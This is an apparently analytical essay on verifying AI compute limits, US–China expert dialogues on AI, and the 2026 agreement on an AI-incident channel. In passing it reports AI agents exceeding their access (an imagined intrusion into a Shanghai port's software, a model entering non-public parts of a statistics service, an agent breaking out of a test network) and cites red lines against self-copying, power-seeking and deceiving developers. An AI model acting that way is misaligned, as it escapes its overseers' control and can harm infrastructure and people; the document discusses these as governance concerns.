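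Published estimates allow a rough comparison of the two arguments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's computing power. That implies a total of around 2 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is 30,000. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second at full use and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, 30,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in a little over three months.

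So the hidden chips could support a lot of AI development. That may be tolerable under Plan A, because the licensed companies would have far more chips and would stay ahead. Under MIRI's treaty, everyone else would have stopped, so a secret project of the same size could overtake them. A scheme that allows more development can therefore tolerate less complete declarations, but it carries other risks.

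The smuggling estimate also raises doubts about the figure of 98.5 per cent, which describes a search that nobody has attempted. Nvidia's customer records identify the first buyer, but smugglers hide the later ones. Even if the records accounted for every other chip in China, searchers would have to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled ones to leave only 30,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled, a range so wide that searchers could not tell how many were left to find. The problem may shrink as newer chips replace the old stock.

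Alexander writes that the monitoring technology for the whitesites would take one or two years to prepare. MIRI, citing an earlier study, gives two to five years for chips secure enough to monitor remotely, and knew of no significant progress since. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Plan A puts auditors inside the building to watch over the equipment, while a remotely monitored chip needs built-in protection.

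### Objections and replies

A government that lets a rival examine its data centres may give away its companies' methods. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that wanted to train above 10^22 FLOP would have to show the technical body all its code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the body would log their access, but they could still remember what they saw. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and consider the risk worth taking. Their treaty would reduce the risk somewhat, because methods for building better AI are less valuable when nobody may use them.

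Baker and colleagues offer the better technical answer, in which machines compare the secret data with the declaration and show the inspector only whether they match. This would resemble managed access under the chemical treaty, which lets an inspector check quantities without seeing the process. But chemical inspectors could use ordinary scales and records, while the machines needed for AI inspections hardly exist.

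Military and intelligence computers are a harder case. Many such sites would exceed the 16-chip limit even if they did no AI work. The draft allows more automated checks and less foreign access at these sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might think this unfair. Foreigners would also have the least access to the places where a government is most likely to put a secret project. Britain's trials at four military sites in the 1980s, where inspectors saw a random selection of places, suggest that a compromise is possible. However, inspectors could not tell by looking at a randomly chosen server whether it was breaking codes or training a model.

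Many Americans would object that the United States is ahead and should stay there. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "essential" that America and its allies keep their lead over authoritarian governments, and says that access to chips is the most important ingredient in developing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, and argue that losing so short a lead matters less than human extinction. This argument will persuade only people who already take the danger very seriously. Baker and colleagues offer sceptics a more practical reason, which is that Washington could allow some sales it now bans outright if it could check how foreign customers use American chips.

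China has the opposite worry, that limits would fix it in second place. Alexander says the Plan A team expects Beijing to agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. That is reasonable for Plan A, which lets both countries advance at the same speed under the same ceiling. It is less convincing for MIRI's treaty, which restricts research into better AI chips and requires both Washington and Beijing to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment. China's factories are behind Taiwan's, and these rules could keep them behind. In return, members could normally buy finished AI chips from one another, which would give China legal access to chips that American export controls now deny it.

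Declaring its computing power would have drawbacks for China even if the scheme set no limits. A truthful declaration would include smuggled chips, and Beijing would want to know beforehand what Washington planned to do about the people who supplied them. It would also show how much computing power China lacked. The weaker side in an arms race often prefers to keep its rival uncertain about its strength, as the Soviet Union did when it refused inspectors in the 1950s.

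Better algorithms could defeat all these schemes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. On that trend, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about two chips within two years to give the same protection. They propose banning research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and having inspectors interview the researchers. They call this "normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

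Plan A also tries to slow such research, though less drastically, and readers argued about this under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One wanted penalties for researchers who share new methods. Someone replying for the project warned that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it secretly, and counting chips would not reveal it. This is a serious problem for any compute declaration, because counting chips helps inspectors only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them.

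Another objection is that a state that tracks chips, training runs and researchers could abuse that power at home. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superhuman AI, which would be worse. That may be true, but the reply compares their treaty with a catastrophe. Citizens asked to accept the early stages, when the catastrophe is still disputed, might reasonably want stronger safeguards against abuse.

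### How far officials have gone

The closest official measures are one-sided. President Biden's order, since revoked, required owners of large clusters to report their location and computing power, but only to the US government. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended checking the location of AI chips, according to TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025), although the details were still unclear. The purpose was to enforce export controls, since chips that report their position to Washington would help to find smugglers. The same technology could later support a treaty, but China is unlikely to accept a device designed by the government it wants protection from. American tracking of chips in Chinese hands may also make Beijing more suspicious of the idea.

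The schemes are more complete than many arms-control proposals were at this stage, but they have involved much less joint drafting by experts from rival states. The RAND paper, the two MIRI papers and Plan A all come from organisations in the United States and Britain. The 1962 statement on sealed seismic stations was much less detailed, but three Soviet scientists had signed it, and Khrushchev took it up within weeks. MIRI's fifteen-article proposal, by contrast, has no Chinese signatories.

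The people proposing these schemes have not found a government that wants to take the lead, either. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Kokotajlo has been making his case to the public, for example in a podcast interview recorded in late July 2026 and introduced by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would agree with Kokotajlo, since most of them treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also thought a president who became frightened of AI might simply take over the American companies.

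Some pressure has come from inside the industry, where employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. A verification scheme would depend on employees as interviewees and whistleblowers, because they know how their companies use their chips. But their signatures do not bind their employers or any government.

A more modest proposal is for the US–China dialogue on AI to begin preparing verification measures without waiting for the two governments to agree on any limit. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to defeat the equipment before anyone relies on it. American and Chinese engineers could do both on a small cluster that holds nothing secret. The seismologists in Geneva had likewise been running trials for ten years when negotiations on a test ban opened.

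## Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI, 2019 to 2026

Some American and Chinese experts have discussed AI and national security since October 2019, but they have not drafted a joint scheme for declaring compute. In the best documented of these dialogues, between Brookings and Tsinghua University, each side produced a glossary of AI terms. Participants also claim some credit for a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. The claim is plausible, but the American government already held the position that the two presidents endorsed. The two governments' first talks on AI, in May 2024, went badly, although the experts had been meeting for more than four years.

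### How the Brookings–Tsinghua talks work

Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, helped start the dialogue because he worried about an arms race. A computer program had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people in both capitals were already talking about a race in AI. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), he recalled that the two countries had little trust in each other and hardly discussed the subject. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), remembered Brookings raising the idea with a former Chinese vice foreign minister in July 2019, at a forum that Tsinghua hosted. The teams first met that October.

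By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, became head of the American team after leaving government. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest have funded the talks. The teams meet in neutral countries, sometimes around the Munich Security Conference, and they met online during the pandemic. They published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this made people more willing to talk, and he also gives a lot of credit to the dinners.

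Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful memos were those about how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts do not know how badly an AI system can perform in unfamiliar conditions, they will expect China to deploy unsafe weapons early and may feel they have to do the same. A memo showing that Chinese experts understand the problem removes one reason to hurry, provided that Chinese commanders listen to those experts.

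The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, took care not to reveal which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, she could put Americans and Chinese on the same side. The two delegations took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider says their different choices showed what each considered most dangerous.

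### Two glossaries

The experts often found they were using the same word for different things. They took encouragement from the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after years of difficult talks. But the AI experts compared existing definitions instead of trying to agree on shared ones. They discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, using definitions that each government's agencies had already published. That August each side released its own list.

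Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) makes no such division, but it counts the staff, services and transport that keep a weapon in use as part of a "weapons system". Two negotiators could easily agree to limit "offensive AI weapons systems" but understand that commitment quite differently.

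The American list draws on government publications where it can, but none of its definitions is official, and the experts had to write some themselves. They have been adding terms more closely related to incidents. In February 2025, the two sides exchanged 20 terms for AI risks, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

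The American experts define "loss of control" as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Unlike California's definition, theirs does not require anyone to be hurt, so it would probably cover the imagined agent in the Shanghai port's software, at least until the engineer shut it down.

By contrast, the experts' definition of "catastrophic risk" sets a much higher threshold than California's. It requires permanent harm to at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or the immediate loss of at least half its infrastructure or livable environment. In the United States, 20 per cent of the population is about 68 million people, whereas California's threshold is just over 50. A notification agreement that used this definition as its trigger would almost never apply. Negotiators could use the glossaries to find such disagreements early, but they would still have to write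 their own definition of an incident.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Shortly before the official talks of May 2024, the American participants reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both teams agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over that decision when they met in Lima in November 2024. Kahl later said that the dialogue had revealed this area of agreement and that the two presidents had endorsed it.

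Forrest went further and attributed the presidents' agreement to the publication of the glossary. That is unlikely, because the experts had announced their consensus months before either list came out, and the American list has no entry on nuclear command.

The American government had adopted the principle well before the summit. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match them. Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office when the review appeared, so officials could just as easily have brought the idea to the dialogue as taken it from there.

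Official negotiation is another explanation for the Lima agreement. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe the agreement as the most significant advance from the government talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that it was "a breaking of the seal", meaning that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

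Xi could easily accept the agreement because it required very little of China. It limits no weapon and requires no inspection, and few leaders would want a machine to decide when to launch. The Track 2 consensus may still have helped by showing American officials that people close to Beijing were comfortable with the wording. That seems the most one can fairly credit to the dialogue, and only the Chinese officials who prepared the summit could confirm it.

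A broader and perhaps stronger claim for Track 2 is that it helped put AI on the official agenda. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior American official who takes part in such talks said that without them AI would probably not have been among the results of the presidents' November 2023 summit. The speaker argued that the subject was so complicated that officials needed to get comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. The speaker has an obvious interest in saying so, but getting a subject onto an agenda takes much less influence than supplying an agreement.

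The Lima principle is also narrower than some accounts of it, such as the Los Angeles Times report that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Lima wording allows an AI system to examine satellite data, conclude that missiles are on their way and alert the president, because a human still makes the decision. A ban on AI in command and control would rule this out. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, thinks such a ban is unrealistic. He suggests breaking the decision process into steps and looking for those where both countries would find AI unacceptable.

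### The official talks in Geneva

At their November 2023 summit near San Francisco, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the American export controls on chips.

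Ryan Hass, who had helped run the Track 2 talks, called the meeting "shambolic" in a July 2026 conversation with David Edelman that Brookings published. He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda and the likely results. Sullivan's explanation is that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap.

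A few weeks of work on the agenda could have rescued the meeting if Hass is right, but would mainly have revealed the disagreement sooner if Sullivan is. Both are probably partly right. In the Lima statement six months later, Beijing accepted a limit, but one that did not affect China's access to chips. Sun describes the Geneva meeting as a cautious but meaningful step.

In the weeks before the Geneva meeting, the Track 2 participants suggested that officials discuss military uses of AI, attacks on hospitals and power grids, the release of dangerous pathogens, and faked videos. They also had some reason to expect little Chinese interest in discussing runaway AI. Hass later observed that his Chinese colleagues had been more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said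 that he did not expect current methods to produce it. Either the American delegation was unaware of this scepticism, or it hoped that Chinese officials would not share it.

A briefing paper can list the points on which the experts agree, but it can't give a newly appointed delegate the experience they gained from years of meetings with the other side. This mattered less in the chemical weapons talks because members of the negotiating teams attended the Pugwash workshops themselves. The AI experts could also set aside export controls, which a Chinese diplomat had little reason to do. A Track 2 agreement therefore shows what people can accept when neither side is bargaining for something else.

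Some subjects may suit one track better than the other. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find common ground. It proposes that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors, and that Track 2 discuss new approaches to safety. This is sensible, since governments hold the secret information that the first two subjects involve, while outsiders can explore half-formed ideas more freely. In 2026 the two presidents agreed to resume official talks and later to set up a channel for AI incidents.

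### An accident between Green-Land and Blue-Land

In the same month as the Geneva meeting, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. Its work came closer to an incident scheme than the glossaries did. Before the meeting, DefenseScoop spoke to the former senior official and to Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. This series of meetings had taken up AI in about 2018, and by 2020 its members were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

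In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" hits an aircraft from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot. Green-Land says the strike was unintended and resulted from an algorithm's mistake. The participants quickly concluded that neither the United States nor China would believe such an explanation from the other. According to a former official, the Chinese participants had preferred to discuss broad principles, but the exercise persuaded them that principles were not enough.

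The group then began to draft standards for investigating such an accident. An investigation might follow a death or the loss of major equipment, such as a tank or a ship. Neither country would let the other lead an inquiry into its military, so the standards would have to give a rival good reason to believe that investigators had found the cause and that the weapon would stay out of use until engineers had fixed the problem. The American members planned to finalise their proposal in Thailand.

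Standards of this kind would address a weakness in any notification scheme. A government can tell another within an hour that an attack was an accident, but its message gives the recipient no reason to believe it. If both countries had already agreed on how to investigate, the sender could at least promise to follow a procedure the recipient knows. But the sender would still be investigating itself, and if it had ordered the attack, it could follow the procedure and report a software fault.

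The group's members met people from the Pentagon's policy and technology offices before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. Former officials can also talk to their old colleagues "over a beer", as one put it, and they hope their Chinese counterparts do the same.

### What the scientists ask for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists and some governance experts from several countries, who publish a statement after each meeting. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who signed later statements. The group has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.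 In its first statement, it asked governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents.

In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes two of them. The first is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and the second is that no system should act to unduly increase its power and influence. Others concern systems deceiving their own developers, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks.

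The Venice meeting in September 2024 considered how to detect when an AI system approaches a red line and how to respond. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories of the meeting's statement wanted states to create an international body through which experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Developers would have to show their own government that their systems would not cross the red lines. The body could later set standards for checking that each country enforced this requirement, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The signatories also called for independent research on verification, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

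The Venice plan covers more of an incident-reporting scheme than anything the bilateral dialogues have published. But it omits details, such as a deadline for reports, that would probably decide whether a negotiation succeeded. It also leaves most of the checking to national regulators, so a suspicious government would have to trust its rival's regulator until the international body had its own ways to check.

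In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people and escape human control. The London statement of April 2026 focuses instead on terrorists, criminals and other private attackers who use AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories expected that within a year attackers with very limited means would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had before. They wrote that some damage was now likely because preparation had fallen behind.

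They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which an AI model would have to be tested before release and its release could be delayed. They wanted a legal compact for this rather than voluntary promises alone. They also called it "essential" for the leading AI countries to have arrangements for sharing signs of AI-enabled attacks. For biology, they proposed tiered oversight, like laboratory safety levels, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

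The London statement would require less of rivals than the Venice statement. Each leading country would develop its own ability to test models, with no international body and no checks by one country on another. Governments may find this easier to accept because Washington and Beijing both fear attacks by private groups, and neither would have to admit that its own companies' systems might get out of control. But the London statement does not address each government's doubts about what the other is doing, which are what make verification necessary.

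### What participants can safely tell each other

The leaks that IAPS worries about can be indirect. If a participant mentions that a company has started testing whether its model can help with biological weapons, listeners may infer that the model has become capable enough to need the test. A sudden increase in safety measures can suggest the same. If an expert keeps bringing up AI-enabled hacking, others may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that he has seen a powerful unreleased system.

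Sharing technical advice can also be risky, because some methods that make a model safer also make it follow instructions better, which is useful in a weapon. IAPS therefore recommends safety research that does little to improve a system's abilities, such as work on how several AI systems behave when they interact. It also sees little risk in comparing national regulations, discussing red lines or reviewing published findings on how AI systems fail. Sharing details of how companies protect their models from theft is riskier, because a listener could use them to get past the protection.

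Most of this advice favors discussions that participants can have using public information. The glossaries largely meet this standard because many of their definitions come from official publications. But the standard also requires people with unpublished evidence, who may know the most about a danger, to withhold it. IAPS accepts that some discussions would be more productive if participants could cite such evidence.

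Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to avoid concentrating on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. The Brookings–Tsinghua and Thailand groups have concentrated on them anyway. But this advice was mainly for meetings of AI researchers about systems that escape control. Former generals and diplomats know less about how to train a better model, so they have less to leak on that subject, and military accidents are the problem they meet to solve.

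IAPS does not address the separate risk of espionage. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted to get information to Beijing and an intelligence report might get it there faster. That reasoning applies to a message about accident standards, but not to company secrets on a participant's laptop.

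Experts can design an incident-reporting scheme with public information alone, but governments would have to disclose non-public information to use it. For example, a government that reports how an AI agent broke out of a test network also reveals that one of its companies has an agent capable of doing so. The experts can postpone this problem by discussing invented countries, but officials will face it when they send a real notification.

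### How close the Chinese participants are to the state

Guest and colleagues argue that the Chinese government has more political influence over universities and companies than the American government does. The Chinese government is also more directly involved in advanced AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose founding and current chairmen took part in the Beijing red-lines meeting, receives money from the central and city governments. Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan, who have both taken part in IDAIS, are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

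Such ties can make a remark hard to interpret. During a discussion of acceptable error rates in the series that later met in Thailand, a Chinese participant said that 75 per cent safety was enough, and described the consequence of failure as "one dead American". The Americans could not tell whether he was joking. The former official who told the story called him a "Chinese official". If he did hold office, the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than its name suggests, and the Americans also had to wonder whether his view was personal or official.

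Chinese participants' views vary, however. Lu pointed out that his doubts about AGI are his own, and Xiao said that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about whether it will arrive soon. The American teams also have ties to government. Kahl left a senior Pentagon post shortly before he took over the delegation, and the Thailand group briefed the Pentagon on its plans.

The more serious difficulty is that American participants cannot judge how well their Chinese counterparts can get proposals to Chinese officials. Americans can read their own government's policies on military AI and ask former colleagues what became of a proposal. Schneider noted in 2025 that the Chinese side had yet to publish comparable policies. Without them, an American participant may know that a Chinese colleague agreed with a proposal, but not whether anyone in the Chinese military has read it.

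## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In late September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which experts in both countries had been publicly recommending since at least May. The official announcements were short and did not define "incident". The experts' designs are far more detailed. They resemble the official channel in outline, but any official arranging for two rivals to warn each other might have come up with the same outline on their own.

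### Two American designs

The closest match came from IAPS, the institute that also advises on which topics are safe for Track 2. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a provisional design for a dedicated line for urgent notices between Washington and Beijing. It was published after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, probably in June or soon after. The paper mentions an executive order on AI oversight that seems to date from June.

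The proposal defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised, and the danger to life or property calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. Washington could send a notice if criminals stole an American model and used it to attack power stations in several countries, but not if the attackers were Chinese military hackers, because clearly hostile acts by a state would go to other mechanisms. The channel would carry only technical facts, and neither government would have to send anything.

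Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run both ends of the channel, since they expect worsening relations to disrupt military channels more than civilian ones. In Washington, the State Department, which runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, could lead, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading AI companies. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. The two governments would also exchange non-emergency messages regularly to keep the channel working.

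Elmgren and Koh's framework has three tiers, which would determine when officials use the channel and how they handle each case. It draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. They also suggest a common message template based on existing work, including the OECD's reporting form, the AI Incident Database and CSET's scheme for classifying harm. The volunteers' work could therefore shape messages between governments. The OECD's form would need changes first, because it makes the date and the company's name optional. A duty officer in Beijing would need to know when the incident began, whether it had stopped and who was running the system.

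In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would include incident notices. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, with both military and civilian members. Godek and Elmgren recommend a narrow scope but leave it to the participants to define an incident.

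Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such talks that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find it useful. But China cancelled the agreement's meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

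The review after an incident is this design's most valuable addition. The experts who met in Thailand found that neither government would believe the other's claim that a strike was an accident. A standing dialogue would at least give officials a way to ask the other side for evidence.

### Proposals from Chinese scholars

Chinese scholars were asking for something similar before the IAPS design appeared. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what several of them published around the May summit. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for narrow cooperation, including communication mechanisms for AI incidents. She warned that one side might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

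Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed exchanges on incident reporting and on methods for testing models and detecting deepfakes. It is not clear whether she meant exchanging the incident reports themselves or only information on how each country collects them. Exchanging the reports would go further than notification, because each government would also learn about failures that had not crossed a border. Cai also wanted mechanisms for crisis communication and early warning, limited to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and loss of control over autonomous systems.

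Cai's exclusions address a different worry than Elmgren and Koh's do. She said China would not join a compliance system that the United States alone had defined. She also did not want AI security to become an excuse for treating open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchanges as threats. She thought global AI governance must include developing countries, whereas Elmgren and Koh prefer two parties because a larger group would be harder to coordinate.

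By September, Xiao (2026) had a more definite first step in mind. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she suggested that the relevant agencies in each country designate emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis channel. She did not specify which agencies. Her list of subjects covered unexpected behaviour by advanced models, large failures in critical infrastructure, serious AI-enabled cyber events and warnings about vulnerabilities. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, a vulnerability that had not yet caused an emergency would not be an incident.

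### From the May summit to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), published on 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments on AI. He gave no agenda and did not mention incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the aim as a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

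On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade talks, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

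Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) at 11:30 p.m. on 25 September, which is why some accounts date the agreement to the 26th. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's promise of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers to a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet next in November.

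The agreement five days later lacked two details of the American proposal. Bessent had asked for notification, and only for incidents that threatened national security. The published wording refers to communication, which may or may not include a promise to notify, and sets no threshold for which incidents count. The negotiators may have disagreed, or they may have left the details for later because the presidents wanted something to announce.

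The difference between "AI" and "SI" could also cause trouble. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "SI". According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording but kept its own. Nothing changes if "SI" is only a new name for AI, but an American official could one day argue that a fairly simple program that failed in a Chinese factory was not super intelligence and so required no notice.

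On 28 September China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue under the existing trade consultations and had already held the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, in a separate agreement, the governments planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

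In November, Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to a paraphrase in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He also expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. The account is secondhand, but it suggests that Washington was still considering notification. China's public summary did not include these agenda items.

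Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that some minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

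Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act alone in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 Lima agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Lima principle appeared in a statement that each side could hold the other to, while VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, found no mention of the new commitment in any written statement from the talks.

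The Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. Two days before it, the governments had still not announced a date for the November session of the AI dialogue. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What the governments have not decided in public

| | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | What the governments have announced |
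|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | For officials to define in the dialogue | "AI-related incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
| Hosts | State Department with CAISI; Chinese foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration | A coordinating group with official, industry and cybersecurity subgroups | Bessent and He lead the dialogue; no staff named for the channel |
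| Duty to notify | None; voluntary | Procedures to be agreed | Not stated |
| Exclusions | Clearly hostile acts by states, attribution, intelligence, slow-onset problems | Subjects outside a narrow scope | Not stated |
| Routine use | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Regular meetings and information sharing | A dialogue session in November; nothing stated for the channel |
| After an incident | Not a venue for deciding who was to blame | Consultation and review | Not stated |

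The governments have not announced a deadline for notices either. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. EconoTimes found much the same gaps almost two months later, including uncertainty about what either government should do after receiving a warning.

The threshold for using the channel will probably determine how often it is used, and two analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

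The table applies these triggers to three events: the imagined intrusion at the port near Shanghai, a Chinese version of the Medicare case, and the case of Chan's hospital. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said its model had entered non-public parts of a statistics service and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

| Trigger | Port intrusion, no damage | Statistics service entered | Hospital shut down |
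|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elmgren and Koh: urgent danger to life or property | Arguable | Probably not | Probably |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | No | No | Yes |

Triolo's trigger seems the most useful for avoiding a misunderstanding, because during the port intrusion nobody could know whether the agent would do any damage. Its low threshold would also produce more messages, giving the staff practice. But governments may prefer Chan's trigger, which would reveal less about their companies' agents. Triolo himself thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

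Bessent's description also leaves out questions from the affected side. He spoke of one government warning the other about its own side's models, but the defenders at the port might notice the intruder before the American engineer did, and would then want to ask Washington whether it was an accident. A channel for "communication" could carry that question, though a system designed only for notices might have no form for it and nobody assigned to reply.

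### Mythos, Hugging Face and the think tanks

The presidents agreed to talks in May, before IAPS published its design for the channel, so Elmgren and Koh can't have prompted the talks. They could still have influenced the more specific idea of an incident channel, which Bessent proposed several months later.

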